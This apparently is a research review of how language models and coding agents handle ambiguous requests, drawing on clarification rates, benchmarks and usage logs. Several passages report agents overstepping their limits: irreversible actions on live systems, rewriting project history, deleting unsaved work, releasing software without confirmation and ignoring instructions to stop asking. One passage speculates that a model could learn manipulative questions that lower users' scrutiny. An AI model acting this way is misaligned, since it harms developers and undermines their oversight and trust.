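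*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested how models handle unstated requirements, using 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. The researchers left some out of the prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. Models often guessed the unstated requirements correctly, but not consistently, and their guesses were more likely than usual to get worse when a developer updated the model. Writing every requirement into one prompt didn't solve the problem, because the models had trouble following such long instructions.

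Images supply some of the information that written questions leave out. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) collected 653 questions that people had posted with images on Korean websites. In one, a person shows a ceiling fitting and asks, "How do I remove this?" The researchers rewrote each question to say what the person was asking about and what they wanted, then tested models on both versions.

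| Model | Original question (%) | Explicit question (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 |

The smallest model gained the most from the explicit wording, so larger models were probably better at filling in the missing context. Web search raised GPT-5's score on the original questions by 7.6 points, compared with 9.6 points from the explicit wording.

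Some of that gain comes from information added to the rewritten questions rather than from better understanding of intent. The rewrites describe what is in the picture, and some name a video game that the model would otherwise have had to recognise. The benchmark also excludes questions that strong models already answered well, so its low scores don't represent performance on everyday questions about images.

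Models also infer wishes that the user doesn't have. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), models had to identify a person's goals in planning problems, such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. Even after a simulated user answered their questions, Gemma-4-26B added goals the user didn't have in 16% to 44% of its answers, depending on the problem and the prompt. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19% to 53%, and Mistral-Small-24B did so in 78% to 88% of its answers to the block-stacking problems. In *Omni Demand Understanding* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro watched scenes with sound and had to decide whether anyone wanted something from the assistant. It averaged 72.6% overall but perceived a request in 40.6% of the scenes that had none.

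Some models also infer what a user wants without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) studied, among other things, whether a person sharing their work wants recognition or an evaluation. The researchers could read the inferred intent from the activations of all six models they tested, but three of the models often gave replies that didn't reflect it. Changing those three models' activations made their replies reflect it more often. This resembles detecting missing information without mentioning it, except that here the better response would not be a question.

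### When a guess or a stated assumption is better

Asking a clarifying question is often not worth the interruption because the model would guess correctly. The clearest examples are the 70 benign tasks in *LHAW*. When the deleted detail was background context in MCP-Atlas, such as who "the team" was, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 91.7% of the tasks without asking, and being able to ask did not improve its success rate. When the deleted detail was a constraint, such as a threshold or a deadline, it succeeded on 36.7% without asking and 77.5% when it could ask.

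Other parts of a request can make up for a missing detail. Wen and colleagues removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how a drug treats eczema, and DR Tulu's report still scored 100. But when a question about bleeding no longer mentioned that the patients had just had their tonsils out, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83 to 42. The two deletions look similar, so a model would need some medical knowledge to see that only the second changes the answer.

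A stated assumption works best when the user can check it quickly and correct it easily, as with a note above a chart that reads "I've used the calendar quarter." The same kind of note is easy to miss inside a long research report, and correcting the assumption may mean running the whole search again.

It also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) studies vague instructions for managing live computer systems and cites real incidents in which coding agents from several companies took irreversible actions on such systems. If an agent isn't sure which database to delete, it should ask, even if its first guess is probably right.

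Agents don't always have to stop work to ask a question. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can send a question in the coding tool Codex and continue with the parts of the job that don't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before making consequential decisions. Each question then holds up less work, so it should be worth asking more of them.

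Models often answer questions that lack key information, and their answers are less accurate when they do. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions with the name of the person or thing removed. The models asked for clarification or refused in only 33.7% of cases. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and incomplete versions of a question. It got only the complete version right in 97 of these cases and only the incomplete version right in 20.

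### What model differences imply about filtering

Leading models differ in how often they ask for missing information. On the same MCP-Atlas tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of trials and Gemini 3 Flash in 50%. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini obtained nearly all the missing facts in a set of logic problems, while some other models usually stopped asking too soon. These results don't fit the idea that all the leading developers filter in the same way and that filtering stops models from asking, since their models would then all ask rarely. Modern training therefore doesn't inevitably produce a model that won't ask.

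This doesn't rule out filtering as a cause. OpenAI might have kept more unclear prompts than Google, or it might have removed just as many and then used another method to teach GPT-5.2 to ask clarifying questions. Neither company has published the data needed to tell.

Differences in how often a single model asks questions are more informative, since its training data stays the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of trials on MCP-Atlas and 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. A one-paragraph description of the user raised its number of questions from 124 to 266. Prompts can also discourage questions. To stop Claude Fable 5 overplanning on ambiguous tasks, Anthropic suggests telling it, "When you have enough information to act, act". A low rate of asking on one benchmark may therefore be due as much to the instructions and the harness as to training.

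The results for deep research agents best fit the filtering claim. Wen and colleagues note that developers typically train such agents on fully specified questions. When the most information was missing, the two specialised agents, DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi-DR, asked clarifying questions in at most 2% of cases, while GPT-5.4, a general model, asked in 13% to 18%. GPT-5.4 and DR Tulu ran in the same framework with the same tools, so the setup can't explain the difference between them.

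But DR Tulu is also a much smaller model, and its developers trained it to produce finished reports. Its public version doesn't support follow-up messages, so users couldn't answer a clarifying question if it asked one. On DeepResearch Bench, it stated an assumption in 51% of cases and asked a question in 1%, so it had detected missing information in at least half the cases. Whatever its training data lacked had a more visible effect on how it responded to missing information than on whether it detected it.

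## What deployed assistants do with unclear requests

Benchmark authors decide how many of their requests are unclear, so benchmarks can't show how often people send unclear requests in ordinary use. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, made a rough estimate from 3,580 queries in five existing test sets. Most of the queries (2,500) came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. GPT-4o sorted them, and a query could belong to more than one category:

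- Incomplete (18.3%): the query lacks essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?"
- Ambiguous (1.9%): the query has several readings, as in "What is a transformer?"
- Subjective (18.7%): the answer depends on opinions or values.
- Open-ended (76.2%): many detailed answers would be acceptable.

By this count, about a fifth of the queries were underspecified or ambiguous. Under a looser test, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all judged that 1,881 of the queries (53%) needed more context. These include questions like "Is coffee good for you?", which has a reasonable general answer and a better one for someone with high blood pressure. The models proposed more than nine follow-up questions per query on average. Human raters considered about 76% of a sample of these follow-up questions important, though they didn't have to answer them.

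People on Chatbot Arena are often testing models, so their queries may not be typical. Herlihy and colleagues also found underspecified requests to be common in 600 queries from OpenAssistant, another public collection. They suspected that novices would send even more, because many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting.

For comparison, graders rated about 10% of the prompts in Tülu 3's training data poor or very poor. The gap between 10% and 20% is consistent with developers having removed some unclear prompts, but it is weak evidence because the two studies used different scales.

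### How often chat assistants ask

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted questions and corrections in three sets of English conversations. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access in exchange for sharing them. The second set came from Microsoft's Bing Chat. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person plays the assistant. The paper lists 55,344, 13,100 and 490 dialogues respectively. (It also lists exactly two messages per dialogue in every set, although it analyses longer conversations, so these may be counts of exchanges.)

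GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on 108 messages. Only seven of those messages were clarifications, so the clarification rates are less certain than the size of the dataset suggests.

| Share of turns (%) | AI assistant | Human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks for or offers clarification | 2 | 2 |
| User asks for or offers clarification | 6 | 3 |
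| Assistant gives more than the user asked for | 45 | 5 |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18 | 3 |
| User restates a request | 5 | 4 |

The study's headline result, that AI assistants clarify a third as often as people, compares the assistants with their users. When people played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns.

The human assistants differed more from the AI ones in their follow-up questions, which the study counts separately although they can be clarifying questions in the broader sense. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the AI assistants, but only 1.7 times as many as the human ones. The AI assistants thus seem to have left out many useful questions that are missing from the clarification figures. But the tasks differed between the datasets, and booking requests invite follow-up questions.

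The figures for corrections and restatements may be swapped. The paper's text gives 18% for corrections but also describes another rate, 10.7%, as higher than the correction rate. Either way, users of AI assistants had to repair the conversation much more often than users of human assistants.

A typical correction, from student ChatGPT logs in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), is "no i mean without using boolean". Some users start a new conversation instead. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions began with a corrected or restated version of a request from the previous half hour. The chance that a user's next message was a correction or restatement was 12% at the start of a WildChat conversation and 30% after one such message. This doesn't show that the first misunderstanding caused the second, since some requests are harder than others.

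WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so these rates don't describe current assistants.

### Two counts of questions from Claude Code

More recent data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. Users interrupted it in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

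The 46% pushback rate is far above the rate of misreadings because it includes reports of broken code and cases where users changed their minds. The model that identified pushback agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite. Anthropic's figures come from about 500,000 interactive sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.

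The two studies may have counted different things. Baumann and colleagues illustrate a clarification stop with a call to AskUserQuestion, a tool that shows the user a set of options. Their dataset has 8,601 calls to this tool and about 229,000 user prompts. That is 3.8 calls per 100 prompts, close to the 3% they report. If they counted only these calls, they missed every question that Claude Code asked in ordinary text. Anthropic had Claude read the context of each pause and give a reason for it, so Anthropic's count could include those questions. The users also differed, since few Claude Code customers publish their sessions.

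Anthropic's most common reasons for stopping were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing passwords or access (12%)
- to get approval before acting (11%)

Most of these stops probably involved a question whose answer would change what the agent did, but only 13% were explicitly about an unclear request. An agent may also stop because it needs a password, even when the request is clear. Vague requests may also have caused some of the stops about a choice between approaches. Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations, for privacy reasons, and the company acknowledges that some of the questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

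Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions about ambiguous tasks, so the usage data can't show what effect any filter had.

### What silent guesses cost

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions, some from the first release of SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings the developer had left an important gap in the request. Misreadings of underspecified requests therefore made up about 12% of all the episodes. In one such case, an agent had to divide content into pages and chose infinite scrolling, but the developer wanted explicit page navigation.

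These mistakes were rarer than the high rate of pushback suggests. Tang and colleagues found about 13 episodes of any kind per 100 user turns in code editors and 5 per 100 at the command line. If misreadings of underspecified requests made up 12% of episodes in both settings, they occurred about 1.6 times per 100 turns in code editors and 0.6 times at the command line. These estimates are rough, partly because the model that assigned causes matched expert labels only 72% of the time.

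A more common cause, in 36% of episodes, was that the agent failed to follow an instruction it had clearly received. Asking more clarifying questions would have prevented few of these failures.

In 90.5% of episodes, the damage was wasted effort and lost trust. In 8.4%, the agent did easily reversible damage to code or systems, such as breaking a build. Other agents put the wrong page on a live website or saved work to the wrong branch of a project. A clarifying question could have prevented these mistakes if the instructions were unclear, but the paper doesn't report whether they were.

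Only 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to it. In another, an agent finalised a software release without confirmation. In most of the 11, the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised, so these are poor examples of harm from ambiguity.

The rate of lasting damage was low partly because developers were watching for problems. In 91% of the cases where the log showed that a problem had been fixed, the agent fixed it only after the developer pushed back. An agent working unattended could build on a wrong guess for much longer.

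People can also give up when an assistant keeps misreading their requests. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected users' accounts of AI failures. One participant wanted small changes to some commands, kept getting entirely new ones, and eventually switched to another programming language.

### What developers say they want

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022, it acknowledged that its models tended to guess what a user meant when a request was ambiguous. Its first *Model Spec*, published in 2024, included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The 2025 version, which Mowshowitz covers in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, says "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

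Under the newer wording, an assistant can follow the rule while hardly ever asking a question, which studies that count only questions would miss.

The 2025 rule is also only a guideline, the kind of rule that developers and users can most easily override. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI's models follow a chain of command that combines the *Model Spec* with instructions from OpenAI, developers who build products on the model, and users. For example, a company that tells the model to return only code is in effect telling it not to ask clarifying questions.

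Anthropic encourages other developers to train their models to ask about ambiguous tasks, but it also suggests prompts that can discourage questions, as it does for Claude Fable 5.

### How a product changes the rate

A product's instructions can make the same model ask clarifying questions much more or much less often. Shaikh and colleagues trained a small model to predict, from a user's first message, whether the user would later have to correct or clarify something. When it predicted that they would, the researchers added an instruction for the assistant to ask for clarification, and when it predicted a follow-up, they added one to ask a follow-up question.

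On a benchmark made from WildChat prompts, using a predictor of user behavior raised the share of appropriate responses from Llama 3.1 8B to 54% without retraining the model. Models tested without the predictor averaged 23%. They correctly asked nothing in 96% of the cases where no question was needed, but asked in only about 2% of the cases where one was. The method would probably work less well in practice, because a similar predictor chose the test prompts, and such predictors were only modestly better than chance at anticipating what users would do.

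Describing the user as busy or available can also change how often a model asks questions, as it did in simulated tasks by Pu and colleagues.

How often Claude Code stops to ask also depends on the task. In the SWE-chat data, agents did so in 6.8% of turns when users wanted them to write or change code, and in 2.7% when users wanted an explanation or a test.

Other features can take the place of clarifying questions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent writes a plan before it changes anything. The tool call that ends planning made up 0.1% of all tool calls in the SWE-chat data but 14.7% of the last calls before a user interrupted. Users apparently read the plan, saw that it wasn't what they wanted and stopped the agent before it wrote any code. A count of clarifying questions would leave out misunderstandings exposed this way.

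A deployed assistant sometimes has nobody to ask about an unclear request. Anthropic estimates that at least 27% of the tool calls made through its public API happen without any involvement from a person. If a developer removes the question tool from an agent that runs overnight, calls to that tool fall to zero, even though the model and its training data haven't changed.

Even in interactive sessions, users watch less closely as they gain experience. New Claude Code users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users hadn't stopped supervising, since they also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

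### Do users mind the questions?

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 participants make everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of them two clarifying questions before it answered. These participants were more satisfied and felt that the assistant understood them better.

Participants who had answered the assistant's questions also checked its answers less carefully. They spent less time reviewing them, asked for fewer changes and more often accepted them as they were, including the faulty ones. Each participant saw three answers, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, someone buying a smart lock needed it installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. A faulty answer would fit that preference but miss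 the deadline. Participants were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a part of the decision that the assistant had asked them about.

The assistant's answers also matched the preferences these participants had just given, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked questions from the effect of getting a more personal answer. But it does show that satisfaction is a poor measure of whether the questions helped. A model rewarded for user satisfaction could learn to ask questions that make people feel understood and less inclined to check its work.

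This experiment provides little evidence about whether clarifying questions annoy people. The researchers chose the best of three candidate questions for each part of a decision, each question offered two clear options, and no one had to answer more than two questions at a time. Needless questions might have had the opposite effect.

Tang and colleagues provide some evidence that confirmation requests annoy developers. Some coding agents broke instructions to stop asking for confirmation, and some kept asking after developers had repeatedly objected. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. A request for permission to run a command isn't usually a clarifying question, but users may get tired of both.

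### What the logs leave out

Logs seldom record what the user wanted. Researchers can count an assistant's wrong guess if the user complains, but they may miss it if the user leaves or accepts the answer without noticing the problem.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 63% of them, and in 79% of those conversations the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues the wrong goal but its response is plausible enough that the user doesn't object.

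The 79% partly reflects how short the conversations were. In 63% of them, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain about the response. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models, including GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the prompts. Failures became much less common and most were still invisible, but these were all single-message conversations, so the users couldn't have objected.

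A model that identifies a silent mismatch has to guess what the user wanted, just as the assistant did. *MonitrLLM* avoids this by asking users to describe what went wrong. Misinterpretation was the most common failure in its sample (15 of 45 cases), and the researchers could understand most of the failures only by reading the user's note alongside the conversation. The sample is small and includes only people who chose to report failures, so it can't show how common misinterpretation is in general.

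Correct guesses are just as hard to detect in logs. If someone asks about colleges in Rochester and the assistant guesses the right city, the log looks the same as it would for a clear request. Without knowing how many requests needed a clarifying question, nobody can say whether asking in 3% of turns is too little.

The training data is also private, and even a sudden change in how often an assistant asks clarifying questions would be hard to trace to the removal of ambiguous prompts, since a company can change the model, its instructions and its question tool in the same update. The company could check whether the model caused the change by running the old and new models on the same requests with identical instructions and tools.
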